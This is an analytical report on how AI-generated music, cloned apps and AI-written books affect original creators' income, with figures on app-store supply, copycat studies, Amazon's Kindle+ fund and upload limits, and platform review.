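The best-known forecast comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The forecast is that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, possibly as much as €4 billion. Deezer, which took part in the study, repeated the forecast in a July 2026 press release and called AI a "colossal, even critical, challenge" for music creators. In the same release, Deezer described the effect on human artists' royalties on its own service as minimal.

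The study projected that AI music would bring in about 20 percent of streaming services' revenue by 2028. The supply of AI music has since grown very quickly, but listening has not kept up. On Deezer, non-fraudulent plays of AI tracks would have to rise 44-fold, from at most about 0.45 percent of streams to 20 percent, by the end of 2028. That would require doubling about every five and a half months. Even AI uploads have taken more than six months to double since April 2025, although uploading a song is much easier than finding listeners for it.

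On the evidence from Deezer, streaming is well behind the forecast, and 20 percent by 2028 looks unlikely. But the share may already be higher on other services, since most are larger than Deezer and few have been as strict about recommending AI tracks. The generators are also improving, and the share could rise suddenly if a big service filled its sleep or study playlists with AI music, or made the music itself and kept the royalties.

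The forecast is more plausible for music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for advertisements, videos and films. The study projected that AI would take about 60 percent of their revenue. Library customers need music that suits a scene and has clear rights, and most of them don't care who composed it. Buyers of stock images have similar needs, and human artists sold roughly 30 percent fewer stock images after AI images arrived. Composers of library music may therefore lose far more than recording artists, and Deezer's figures would not show those losses because they happen outside streaming.

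## Do cloned apps take users from the originals?

Some clones do, but established apps have probably lost few users to them so far. The best measurements predate AI coding tools and suggest that well-made clones take users from the original, while poor ones bring it a few. AI has since made well-made clones much cheaper to produce. No study from 2026 appears to have estimated how AI-made clones affect the apps they copy, so this answer relies on older studies and figures on new apps in general.

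App developers earn from purchases, subscriptions and advertising instead of a royalty pool, so a clone costs them money only if it takes their users.

### Many more apps, hardly more downloads

Developers released about 890,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2016 and only about 420,000 in 2022, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). After AI coding tools arrived, new apps rose 30 percent in 2025, to about 600,000. The Information, also using Sensor Tower data, reports 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. By the end of June, the total for 2026 was about 560,000, twice that of the first half of 2025.

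Downloads from the App Store grew 3 percent in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2 percent in the first half of 2026. A rival firm, Appfigures, estimates that worldwide app downloads fell 2.7 percent in 2025, to 106.9 billion, according to 9to5Mac. The two firms may disagree because they cover different stores. They agree closely on the rise in supply. Appfigures found 80 percent more new iPhone apps in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and 60 percent more across Apple's and Google's stores together, according to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026). A third firm, AppMagic, estimates that only about one in ten apps launched in 2025 got meaningful attention (Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through*).

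AI increases the amount of code far more than the number of finished programs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, which are packaged versions ready for use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. A copyist can skip some of that work, because the original already shows which features people want.

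They also counted new apps in several stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. They couldn't see downloads for iPhone apps, so they counted ratings. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet each month's new apps together collected about as many ratings in 2025 as in 2024. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 percent to 86 percent. On Google's Play Store, new apps rose less, from about 42,000 to 60,000 a month, and downloads of new apps were also flat.

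Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps gave users neither new hits nor better-suited alternatives, but the claim about alternatives may be too strong. Sensor Tower counted about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025. If 21 percent of them got at least ten ratings, that is about 27,000 apps. Fourteen percent of the 235,800 released a year later is about 33,000. The number of apps that found some audience may therefore have grown by about a fifth, though this estimate is rough because it mixes two data sources.

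None of these figures is for clones alone, but clones are among the new apps. Total use of new apps didn't rise, so AI-made clones probably haven't drawn large numbers of people away from established apps, unless other new apps lost as many users as the clones gained. The developers most at risk are probably newcomers, since each now shares a fixed amount of attention with many more rivals, some of them clones.

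Reports that clones are multiplying are anecdotal. TechSpot (2026) describes complaints on social media about AI-made imitations of established apps but gives no figures. The Mac developer and blogger Michael Tsai (2026) says in *Pitching Apps in the AI Era* that many more people pitched him apps in 2026, with "many almost indistinguishable variations in certain categories".

### Impostors where the original is missing

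OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app for making and sharing AI videos, in the autumn of 2025. Within days, more than a dozen impostors were using its name in the App Store. Appfigures found that they collected nearly 300,000 installs and more than $160,000 before Apple stepped in, or about 53 cents an install (EMARKETER's *Sora copycats expose a growing App Store scam economy*). One reached ninth place in the store's photo and video chart. Many were older apps that their owners had renamed overnight, so AI coding played little part in creating them.

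The real Sora was available only in the United States and Canada and required an invitation, according to BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild*. Many people who installed an impostor could not have used the original anyway. The clones probably took few users from OpenAI and did more harm to the people who paid for them.

In September 2026, Meta's AI agent Muse was the most downloaded iPhone app in the US, but Meta had not released it in the Mac App Store. An app called "Muse AI" reached 20th place among downloads in the US Mac store with a description that followed Meta's almost line by line, according to the developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026). "Muse AI" was gone by 29 September, but "Video Player for VLC" was still there. It was the first result in the Mac store for searches for the media player VLC, whose developers distribute their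 Mac version only outside the store.

The Wordle copies of 2022 also filled a gap in app stores, since the original ran only in a browser. When a store lacks the original, an impostor there takes users from it only if they would otherwise have found it elsewhere. That is quite likely for VLC, which anyone can download from its website. It is unlikely for Sora, whose impostors mostly met demand that OpenAI was not yet serving.

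Copying an app was already nearly free in OpenAI's GPT Store and similar stores before AI agents could program whole apps. An "app" there may be little more than written instructions for a chatbot, so a copyist needs only the text. For *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched six of these stores and found 3,509 apps with names that imitated popular ones, and 9,575 cases of cloning. In samples they checked, 18.7 percent of the name imitators and 4.9 percent of the clones were malicious, for example because they tried to steal information. The count of imitators may be too high, since in a trial on ten popular apps, 106 of the 206 suspects had names resembling "Python", a programming language that many honest apps would mention. Xie and colleagues did not estimate whether the originals lost users.

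### How copied games affected their originals

The most detailed measurement, *Copycats vs. Original Mobile Apps* (Wang, Li and Singh, 2018), covers 10,100 action games that 5,141 developers released in the App Store over five years.

They first had to work out which games were copies, using a procedure they describe in an appendix, *Copycat Detection Technical Process*. For each game they combined the store's description with customers' reviews, kept the nouns and verbs, and gave each word a weight:

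how often the word appears in the game's text × log(number of games ÷ number of games whose text contains the word)

Rarer words get more weight, so "zombie" would count for more than "play", which appears almost everywhere. Two games are similar if the same words have high weights in both. An algorithm then sorted the games into groups, and Wang and colleagues treated the earliest release in each group as the original. They counted later games in the group as copies, except those by the original's developer.

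They called a copy deceptive if either its title or its icon resembled the original's. They compared titles by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, and icons with image-matching software that recognises a picture even after it has been resized, rotated or recoloured. They classed a game that played like the original but had its own title and icon as non-deceptive, which puts it somewhere between a direct copy and a substitute.

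The method was right nearly 92 percent of the time, according to *Imitation is the most sincere form of flattery* (2018), a press release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal. One obvious weakness is that the earliest game in a group counts as original even if its developer took the idea from a console game. The share of originals will also tend to fall as more games join each group. INFORMS reports that originals fell from 90 percent to 45 percent of monthly releases between 2012 and 2017. But total releases rose from 50 to more than 400 a month, so the number of originals rose from about 45 a month to at least 180.

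Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the originals when all copies were taken together. But well-made, non-deceptive copies lowered downloads of the original, and poor, deceptive ones raised them. The table shows roughly how much an original's downloads change when downloads of one type of copy double. The percentages are calculated from two of the study's robustness checks, the second of which defines a copy differently.

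| Type of copy | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Well made, own title and icon | −1.6% | −3.0% |
| Well made, similar title or icon | −1.1% | −1.6% (not significant) |
| Poor, similar title or icon | +2.4% | +2.1% |
| Poor, own title and icon | +0.9% | +5.4% |

In both checks, whether the original gains or loses depends more on the copy's quality than on whether it is disguised as the original. A good copy gives players a reason not to get the original, while a poor one leaves them unsatisfied and advertises the original, as counterfeits did for the expensive shoes in Yi Qian's study.

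These effects are small. INFORMS said in its press release that a 10 percent rise in downloads of a high-quality copy cut the original's downloads by nearly 5 percent. The paper's appendix implies a cut of less than half a percent, so INFORMS may have misplaced a decimal point.

The gains to the original from poor copies are also less certain than the losses from good ones. When a game suddenly becomes popular, more people download it and more download its imitations by mistake, which would make the imitations appear to help the original. Wang and colleagues control for search interest and other factors, but that may not remove the problem entirely.

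*The Spillover Effects of Copycat Apps and App Platform Governance* (Cao, Haviv and Li, 2022) found a clearer loss in Chinese Android stores. The study compared the same app across stores where it faced different rivals. If an app does worse where its copies are present, the copies are a likely reason. On average, copies significantly reduced demand for the original, most of all for large and highly rated apps. Developers who faced copies made bigger changes to their apps but received lower ratings, and they became less likely to bring later releases to those stores.

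The two results may differ because people use games differently from other apps. Someone who likes one zombie game may well download a second, but few people need two apps for scanning receipts. Cao and colleagues found copies most common outside games, where I would expect a copy to replace the original.

### Does it pay to resemble a hit?

Imitating the most popular apps seems to be a poor way to attract users, which would limit how many a clone could take from the originals. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Choosing Product Space*, used monthly Sensor Tower data up to May 2021 on 15,743 App Store apps and 29,546 Play Store apps. They grouped apps by the wording of their descriptions and measured how closely each resembled the average app in its group and the group's most popular apps.

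Apps closer to the average had more downloads, and apps closer to the leaders had fewer. Jamison and Yu suggest that many similar apps gather where demand is strong, so it helps to be among them. But a customer who wants something like the leading app will usually get the leading app. The penalty for resembling the leaders was four to eight times larger in the Play Store than in the App Store.

This result applies better to AI-made substitutes than to impostors, because the data leave out most fringe apps and an impostor that disappears within days would barely show up in monthly figures. The result is discouraging for a developer who openly builds another version of a famous app, and it is probably one reason why established apps have kept their users.

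### What has changed since these studies

AI has made cheap copies better. In 2017, someone with little money could make a poor imitation of an app, but a good copy took skilled programmers. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, poor imitations did the original no harm and may have helped it. Now someone with no programming experience can use an AI tool to make a working copy of a simple app, so more copies should be good enough to harm the original.

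Copies can also appear sooner. Jamison and Yu cite an estimate that an app used to take 3 to 12 months to develop, by which time an original had either failed or built up a following. The Chicago engineer Marco Pérez, whom The Star describes, built the scrapbooking app Stampa in about a week in 2026. A clone that takes a week can compete for the original's first customers, much as the knockoff books did. (It also makes such studies harder to repeat. Jamison and Yu assume that new apps cannot be a response to last month's surge in demand, and that is no longer safe.)

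Each lost user probably also costs the original app more than before. Appfigures' totals imply that people spent about $1.46 on apps per download in 2025, up from about $1.17 in 2024, largely because so many apps now charge subscriptions. Studies that count downloads miss this because they treat an impostor that signs up 1,000 subscribers the same as one that gets 1,000 free installs, even though the first does more damage.

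The advertising effect of a poor copy may weaken as copies multiply. One bad imitation in the search results can lead people to the real game, but if there are thirty, some people will give up looking.

### Why many apps are harder to replace than a book or a song

A copied ebook contains everything the reader wanted. A copied app often doesn't, because part of what makes it useful is outside the program.

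The clearest case is an app with network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Suppose a messaging app costs $3 a month and a free clone works identically. A user has an incentive to stay with the original if:

value of each contact × (contacts on the original − contacts on the clone) > saving from switching

Suppose a user has 40 friends on the original app and two on its clone, and each friend is worth 20 cents a month to her. Her friends make the original worth $7.60 a month more to her than the clone, while switching would save her $3 a month, so she stays even though the clone is free and just as good. The clone's developer would have to persuade most of her friends to move at the same time. Novels have hardly any such effect, because the text is the same however many people have read it.

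Accounts protect apps in a similar way. To switch to a clone, someone with five years of notes, photographs or running times in an app would have to move them or lose them. Many apps also depend on services that run on the developer's servers. The Sora impostors could copy the name and icon but not OpenAI's video model.

Updates help protect an app because a copyist has to keep up with each new version. Books rarely have this protection because they seldom change after publication. Jamison and Yu found that apps with more frequent updates had more downloads in both stores, and the effect was more than six times larger in the Play Store. AI agents are probably weakening this protection by making new features cheaper to copy, but the original's developer can still release them first.

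Simple games and single-purpose tools have little of this protection. They work offline, need no account and may never need another feature. New apps of every kind also lack it because they have no community or stored data yet.

Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, had about 20,000 downloads and had made Pérez about $3,000 by July 2026. If a clone had taken a quarter of those users, he would have lost about $750. He could hardly afford to sue over that amount, and he might not have noticed the loss.

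## Do platforms profit from tolerating copies?

Platforms profit a little from tolerating copies. A store that takes a commission earns money when a copy sells, but some of those buyers would otherwise have bought something else. A subscription service pays out about the same total whoever gets the plays or page reads. Most of the harm falls on authors and musicians, so a platform also gains little by removing copies, and it has to pay for the checking.

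### What a store earns from one more sale

Amazon keeps at least 30 percent of an ebook's price under one royalty option and at least 65 percent under the other. On printed books it keeps at least 40 percent. Apple takes 15 to 30 percent of in-app purchases and subscriptions, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. Google long charged the same in its Play Store but agreed to lower its rates after losing an antitrust case to the game developer Epic.

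A $4.99 ebook that earns its author $3.49 brings Amazon about $1.50. If the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing, the full $1.50 is extra income. If the buyer would otherwise have bought a $14.99 original, and Amazon takes 30 percent of that price too, Amazon gets $1.50 instead of $4.50. Amazon therefore gains from a cheap copy unless more than a third of the copy's buyers would have bought the original.

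Amazon loses much less when the copy costs nearly as much as the original. The knockoff of Kevin Roose's book cost $24.69 and the original cost $30, so at equal commission rates Amazon would earn 82 percent as much per sale from the knockoff. Copies priced this close to the original probably also take the most sales from authors.

A similar calculation is possible for AI books in general. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, AI books made up about 12 of every 100 ebooks sold in 2025. Without them, Amazon would have sold about 93, so seven of the 12 were extra sales and five replaced human-written books. But AI books cost about half as much, so Amazon earns about as much from 12 of them as from six human-written ones. AI books would therefore raise the number of copies sold by 7 percent but Amazon's commission income by only about 1 percent. These figures are rough, because the model uses customer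 ratings in place of sales and Amazon keeps a larger share, 65 percent, of the price of the cheapest books.

The sums are also small for apps. The Sora impostors took in more than $160,000 before Apple stepped in. If that is what customers paid and Apple refunded nobody, its commission was between $24,000 and $48,000.

Advertising may bring in more, because sellers pay for it whether or not anyone buys. Amazon sells sponsored places in its search results, and since 28 August 2026 authors have been able to advertise audiobooks there as well as ebooks and printed books (Robinson, 2026, *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*). Someone selling a copy can buy a place next to the original, and the author may then buy one to stay above the copy. Suppose she pays 50 cents a click and one in ten people who click buys her $4.99 ebook. For each sale, she spends $5 on advertising and earns $3.49,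 while Amazon gets $6.50 instead of the $1.50 it would get without the advertising.

Robinson, who coaches authors on advertising, expects AI titles to push up the price of audiobook adverts. Amazon could plausibly gain from this, but it doesn't publish how much of its advertising income comes from copies or from authors defending themselves against them.

### Who pays when the money comes from a pool

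Music services pay out a percentage of their revenue, so one more track hardly changes the total they pay. They even earn a little from bots, because bots need subscriptions. Subscriptions for Michael Smith's 1,040 bot accounts would have cost up to about $10,400 a month, of which the services kept their usual share.

Amazon's reading subscription works differently, because Amazon decides how much to pay out. According to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, the company reviews the size of the fund every month "to make it compelling for authors to enroll". The table gives the average for July and August in four years. The figures up to 2024 come from Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts*, and those for 2026 come from Breed, in *Kindle Unlimited or wide?*

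| July and August | Monthly fund | US payment per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $45.1 million | 0.43 cents |
| 2023 | $49.6 million | 0.40 cents |
| 2024 | $57.8 million | 0.43 cents |
| 2026 | $66.8 million | 0.47 cents |

The payment per page has not fallen since AI books arrived. Dividing the fund by that payment suggests that subscribers read roughly 10.5 billion pages a month in summer 2022 and 14.2 billion in summer 2026. These figures are approximate because the fund is worldwide and the payment is the American one. By this estimate, reading grew by about a third, while the number of new ebooks released each month roughly tripled.

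AI books may reduce other authors' income even if the payment per page doesn't fall. Amazon may set the size of the fund to keep that payment steady. In that case, an extra page read in an AI book costs Amazon about half a cent, and other authors lose nothing through the payment rate. But the fund may instead grow with the number of subscribers, each of whom reads about as much as before. AI books would then take pages, and therefore income, away from human authors. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

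Amazon pays the same whether a subscriber reads a copy or the original, so copies don't save it money. More titles do give it a bigger catalogue to advertise. Ricci (2026) reports in *Kindle Unlimited Is Now Kindle+* that Amazon's product pages now describe the subscription as "Over 5 million eBooks and audiobooks".

### What copies cost the platform

When a customer returns a copy, the store loses its commission. It loses more if the customer stops trusting it. Kindle+ costs $11.99 a month in the United States (Caron 2026, *Kindle+ for Authors*), so a subscriber who cancels costs Amazon about $144 a year before authors' royalties. That equals its commission on 96 copies sold at $4.99, so one cancellation for every hundred copies sold could wipe out the gain. But readers may blame the author instead, as Jane Friedman feared, in which case Amazon loses nothing.

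Clutter doesn't always drive customers away. Total sales on the stock-image marketplace rose after it began allowing labelled AI images, though that evidence doesn't cover direct copies.

Platforms also face pressure from suppliers and governments. The Authors Guild, for example, persuaded Amazon to tighten its rules on summaries. But stricter app review could bring Apple more trouble with regulators. European regulators have been examining its control of the App Store under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, and The Next Web suggests that Apple's dispute with AI app builders adds to that scrutiny.

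### Why checking is costly too

Apple was reviewing roughly 200,000 submissions a week in 2025, according to The Next Web. Most must have been updates, since only about 600,000 new apps came out all year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 33,000 hours a week, or about 830 full-time staff.

In March 2026 developers reported waiting between seven and more than 30 days for Apple to make a decision that used to take one or two. The delay affects honest developers as well as copyists. Marco Pérez built Stampa in about a week, so a developer like him could wait four times as long for approval as he spent programming. Apple could presumably afford more reviewers, so the delay is partly its own choice.

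A bookstore would probably screen for copies with software first, but the software would also flag legitimate books. Suppose 300,000 new ebooks arrive each month and 1 percent of them are direct copies. A filter that catches 90 percent of copies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of other books would flag 2,700 copies and 2,970 legitimate books. If the store deleted every flagged book, more than half of the deletions would be mistakes, and the authors of those books could lose their income during launch week.

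People could check the list instead. At half an hour a book, the 5,670 flagged titles would keep about 18 people busy full-time, which Amazon could easily afford. Building such a filter is harder because AI detectors can't tell a copy from an original. They could miss a fake biography written by hand and flag an honest novelist who used AI.

Detectors for AI-made images often fail on pictures from unfamiliar generators and on rescaled or rotated ones, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). Some AI companies mark their output to make it recognisable, but a screenshot can remove some of these marks.

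### When AI content lowers the platform's own profit

Chaimanowong models a platform that cannot detect AI content and loses money by doing nothing about it. The model covers one narrow topic at a time, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Buyers and creators differ in the breeds, poses and styles they prefer. Each creator makes at most one picture. A handmade picture costs money to make and matches the creator's taste, while an AI picture costs nothing but is picked at random from the mix the AI tends to produce.

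Sales of one kind of picture are:

buyers^α × pictures^(1 − α)

The number α is between 0 and 1. In Chaimanowong's examples it is one half, so doubling the number of pictures without adding buyers raises sales by only 41 percent.

Suppose 100 buyers want pictures of retrievers and 100 want Shiba Inus. If 200 creators make one picture each, split evenly between the breeds, the platform makes 200 sales. If they all switch to an AI that produces a retriever nine times out of ten, they make 180 retrievers and 20 Shibas. Sales are then about 134 and 45, for a total of 179. That is 11 percent less, and the platform's commission falls by the same proportion.

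Both cases have 200 pictures, so the loss comes from the mix, not the volume. Each Shiba picture now earns three times as much as a retriever picture, so some creators may go back to making Shibas by hand, but only if the extra income covers their costs. They have no reason to consider what the platform loses.

Chaimanowong's remedy is a fixed bonus for every work that earns more than a set amount, whether or not its creator used AI. In the example, the platform could set the threshold so that only Shiba pictures qualify. Someone who makes one by hand always gets the bonus, while someone who uses AI gets it one time in ten. A $10 bonus therefore raises the expected earnings from working by hand by $9 relative to using AI. More creators then make Shibas, so the shortage shrinks and sales rise. The platform doesn't need an AI detector because the bonus depends only on what each work earns.

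In Chaimanowong's simulation, the platform's profit per consumer without a bonus was 0.781 out of a possible 0.9. The better of two bonus schemes raised revenue to 0.862 and profit to 0.806, about 3 percent more than without a bonus. Lowering the threshold raised revenue further, to 0.877, but profit fell to 0.789 because the bonuses cost more.

The gain was larger when the simulation ran for ten periods and each new AI model was trained on the previous period's content. Without a bonus, the AI's small errors accumulated until most works suited hardly any consumers. The best bonus raised total profit from 7.602 to 8.191, or about 8 percent.

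These results depend heavily on the platform's share of revenue, because the platform pays the whole bonus but receives only its commission on the extra sales. The share is 90 percent in the simulation, but Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30 to 45 percent.

The paper also solves a simpler case exactly, with two kinds of content, an AI that neglects one of them as in the example, and a platform that keeps 85 percent. The best bonus raises profit by about 2.4 percent. But with lower commissions in the same formula, a bonus no longer raises profit once the platform keeps less than about 64 percent. This keeps the paper's assumption that making a work by hand costs as much as a work normally pays its creator. A store with ordinary commission rates would therefore have no reason to pay the bonus in this example, even though the poor mix reduces its sales.

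The case for paying creators weakens further as the AI improves. Chaimanowong finds that if the AI produced the neglected kind one time in five instead of one in ten, the platform should pay nothing even when it keeps 85 percent. Other models lead to the same conclusion in a different way. In one by Luo, Manzoor and Yang, which Chaimanowong cites, compensation makes creators better off, but the platform earns most without it.

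The model leaves out much of what happens in real stores. In the model, all works are equally good, so buyers don't have to sort through many poor ones. Nobody uploads hundreds of titles or uses AI for only part of the work.

It also has no direct copies, which a bonus based on revenue might reward, because a knockoff of a bestseller can earn more than most original books. Self-publishers could also buy their own books to qualify. Buying a $4.99 ebook 100 times costs $499 and returns $349 in royalties, so if the threshold were $349, any bonus above $150 would make the fraud profitable.

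### Kindle+ and Amazon's AI narrators

Amazon has a more direct interest in AI content when it supplies the AI. In October 2026 it renamed Kindle Unlimited as Kindle+ and let American subscribers listen to audiobooks at no extra cost. Ricci and Caron date the change to 22 October, but Amazon's notices, reproduced in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026), date it to the 21st.

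Robinson complained that Amazon had automatically added AI-narrated audiobooks to the subscription. Authors had made these audiobooks themselves with Virtual Voice, a tool that Amazon promotes as a way to create an audiobook "in minutes" with a choice of 80 voices. According to Amazon's *Pricing, royalties, and reports for audiobooks*, if an ebook is in KDP Select, the programme that gives Amazon exclusive digital rights and puts the book in the subscription, its Virtual Voice edition goes in too.

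An author who objects can withdraw the audiobook or take the ebook out of KDP Select, as Amazon's *KDP Select* explains. Both choices cost the author money. Leaving KDP Select, for example, ends the author's income from subscribers who read the book.

AI-narrated audiobooks are included by default. Authors who paid a human narrator through ACX, the audiobook marketplace of Amazon's subsidiary Audible, have to add the audiobook themselves. If the narrator takes a share of the royalties instead of a fee, the audiobook is not eligible yet.

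Commission rates only partly support the idea that Amazon is steering listeners towards AI narration because it earns more from it. Amazon keeps 60 percent when it sells a Virtual Voice audiobook. By Caron's figures for ACX's new royalty rates, it keeps 50 percent on human-narrated audiobooks exclusive to Audible and 70 percent on those that authors also sell elsewhere. Under the old rates, it kept 60 percent on the exclusive ones. Amazon would probably not have raised royalties on human-narrated audiobooks if it wanted authors to abandon human narrators. A simpler explanation is that Amazon already put Virtual Voice audiobooks into Audible Plus, another subscription catalogue, on the same automatic terms. Contracts with narrators who take a share of royalties are also harder to change, because those narrators have a stake in what the audiobook earns.

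For most authors, the bigger question is how listening affects the shared fund. For October, Amazon announced a fund of $67.7 million plus $3.4 million in All Stars bonuses, a total of $71.1 million. Breed reports a fund of $67.6 million for July and $66 million for August, before audio arrived. Amazon has promised "new funds" to pay for listening but has not published the amount. It can't be inferred from the October total because audiobooks were in the subscription for only the last 11 days of the month.

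The payment per page stays the same only if the fund grows in proportion to the number of pages. If listening added 5 percent to the pages that subscribers get through, Amazon would have to add about $3.4 million a month to the fund. If Amazon added only half of that, the payment for every page would fall by about 2.4 percent, including pages in ebooks that have no audio edition.

Robinson reported on 1 November that authors who had invested in human narration said the change had hurt them most, and he thought Amazon was splitting royalties between the formats. Amazon had not yet announced the October fund, and he expected the payment per page for the first full month in mid-December. Amazon pays once for each page, whether a subscriber reads or listens to it, so an author doesn't lose a payment when a reader switches to the audiobook. Caron calls the change neutral to good for authors, but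 he has the same worry about the payment per page and notes that Amazon hasn't said how long the extra money will last.

Amazon also offers some authors an AI translation service, Kindle Translate, and added Italian and Brazilian Portuguese in June 2026. Audible is adding AI voices and translation for publishers, according to Self-Publishing Advice, and the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, is among those concerned about the effect on human narrators. Editions made this way have the author's consent, unlike knockoffs. But the tools make an extra edition cheaper for everyone, presumably including copyists with AI-written books.

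### What the companies say about their motives

Amazon says it hopes that audiobooks will attract new subscribers and that a wider selection "keeps readers reading". This gives it a commercial reason to want more titles, but doesn't show that it wants knockoffs, which its rules forbid. In September 2026 it lowered the number of new titles an author can create each week, which reduces what it has to sell. It said the change was meant to maintain "a positive publishing experience for all authors".

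Apple has blocked updates to several apps that let people build software by describing it, and in March 2026 it removed one of them, Anything. Apple said it was enforcing a rule that stops apps from changing what they do after review, and was not targeting AI coding. The Next Web suggests a financial motive, because software built inside an app avoids the review that underpins Apple's commission. Both motives may be real, and the rule does protect customers from apps that turn into something else. The dispute is about who controls what runs on an iPhone, so it is weak evidence of Apple's attitude to copies.

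The amounts suggest that large stores leave copies on sale because each one makes so little difference to them that nobody looks for it until someone complains. That would also explain why many copies disappeared soon after a journalist or a famous author wrote in. People who accuse stores of keeping copies on sale for the commission are inferring this from the fact that stores earn one. If Amazon paid eighteen people to check suspicious books, their work would mostly protect authors' income.

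## Do upload limits, fees and review reduce the supply?

Upload limits can reduce the supply if they are low enough to restrict the people who produce the most, but until recently they weren't. Amazon set a limit of three new titles a day in September 2023, and monthly ebook releases roughly doubled over the next two years. A limit of two a week took effect in September 2026, but nobody seems to have counted releases since then. App stores have rejected or removed millions of apps without stopping the growth in new ones.

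### Amazon's limits from 2023 to 2026

Amazon already limited uploads before AI books became common. In September 2023 it lowered the limit "to help protect against abuse", Publishers Weekly reported, although it said it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers". Amazon did not give the new limit in its announcement, but later confirmed to the Authors Guild that it was three new titles a day. The company expected the change to affect very few publishers and let them ask for an exception.

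Amazon set a limit of ten titles a week in 2025, according to Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026). On 21 September 2026 it cut the limit to two new titles per format per week, according to a notice reproduced by Releasebot. Ebooks, paperbacks and hardcovers count separately, so an author can still publish two books a week in all three formats. The change doesn't affect books already on sale. Amazon's rule on disclosing AI text has stayed the same since September 2023, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026).

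| Limit set in | New titles allowed | Most in a year on one account | Ebooks released a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 | 140,000–150,000 during 2023 |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 | about 300,000 by late 2025 |
| September 2026 | 2 a week in each format | 104 in each format | not yet counted |

The release figures, from the NBER summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's work, do not prove that the early limits had no effect, since releases might have grown faster without them. But even Coral Hart published only 200 novels in a year, and the 2023 limit would have let her publish more than five times as many. Few people can have been publishing more than the limit allowed.

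### What two titles a week changes

Hart could now publish only about half as many ebooks on one account. Bill Johns, who aimed for ten books a week, would have to cut back to two. He could pick the most promising ones, but because nobody predicts sales well, he would probably lose some of his better-selling titles.

The effect on the whole store depends on how many people were uploading at that rate. An account that drops from ten titles a week to two lists about 35 fewer a month. If about 870 accounts did so, monthly releases would fall by 30,000, or a tenth. Amazon may not have that many such accounts, even though 870 is a small number for a store its size. Reimers and Waldfogel found only 36 recent debut authors with at least 50 books in the eight subcategories they examined, and an author could publish 50 books in 25 weeks under the new limit. However, one person can publish under many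 names, so counting author names may miss some heavy uploaders.

The wording of the notice would also let someone get around the limit by publishing different books in each format. Two ebooks, two paperbacks and two hardcovers a week would make 312 books a year. Most people would probably not do this, since a book in a single format reaches fewer buyers.

The limit does less to stop direct copies. A copyist who waits for a famous author's new book needs to publish only one title to imitate it. The limit would have made "John Crane Miller" take five weeks instead of one to publish his ten biographies of journalists, but it would not have kept the one about Kashmir Hill off the site.

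The effect should be fairly easy to measure, because Reimers and Waldfogel got their counts from Amazon's search page. The upload limit took effect on the day of the notice, so producers could not rush books out beforehand. The limit would be the likely reason if releases fell sharply in travel, where they had risen about ninefold, but not in education, where they had never risen.

Kobo, a rival ebook store, rejects books instead of limiting uploads. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, has said it turns down 45 percent of the titles people try to upload, according to Holloway, partly so that his staff can spend more time on human authors. Rejecting that many may not shrink the supply. If uploads to Kobo have tripled, as releases on Amazon have, accepting 55 percent of them would still add 1.65 times as many new books as when Kobo accepted nearly everything.

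### Why the limit needs identity checks

Upload limits on each account do little if one person can open several accounts. In July 2024 Amazon began asking some authors for a photo of a government-issued ID, which it compares with their account details. Kill Zone Blog reproduced the notice. Authors who refuse cannot publish and may lose their account, but Amazon still allows pen names and companies, according to Jane Friedman.

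Amazon then tightened its payment rules for authors who receive royalties through a payment service provider, a firm that accepts the money on their behalf. The provider must now take part in Amazon's programme, whose participants verify their customers' identities. This rule has applied to newly added accounts since November 2025 and to existing ones since August 2026. Amazon puts royalties and publishing on hold for authors who do not comply.

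Releases kept climbing steeply after the ID checks began, probably because one person with a valid passport could still upload more than a thousand books a year. The checks matter more now that the limit is low, because a producer needs five accounts to publish 520 ebooks a year and may need a different person's ID for each.

The limit also makes losing an account a bigger penalty. Suppose Amazon closed an account with 445 books on it, as many as Johns has published. At ten a week, the owner could upload them all again in less than a year, if he managed to open another account. At two a week, it would take more than four years. In the entry condition, this raises the penalty but not the chance of getting caught. It could deter people with large catalogues from adding a knockoff to them, but someone with a new account and one book to sell has little to lose.

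### What Apple turns away

In November 2025 Apple added a rule to its App Review Guidelines that forbids developers from using another developer's icon, brand or product name in their own app's icon or name without permission. The table compares Apple's review figures for 2024 (Apple, 2025) and 2025 (Apple, 2026), all of which Apple gives as minimums.

| App Store review | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
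| Submissions reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million | +18% |
| Submissions rejected | 1.9 million | 2 million | +5% |
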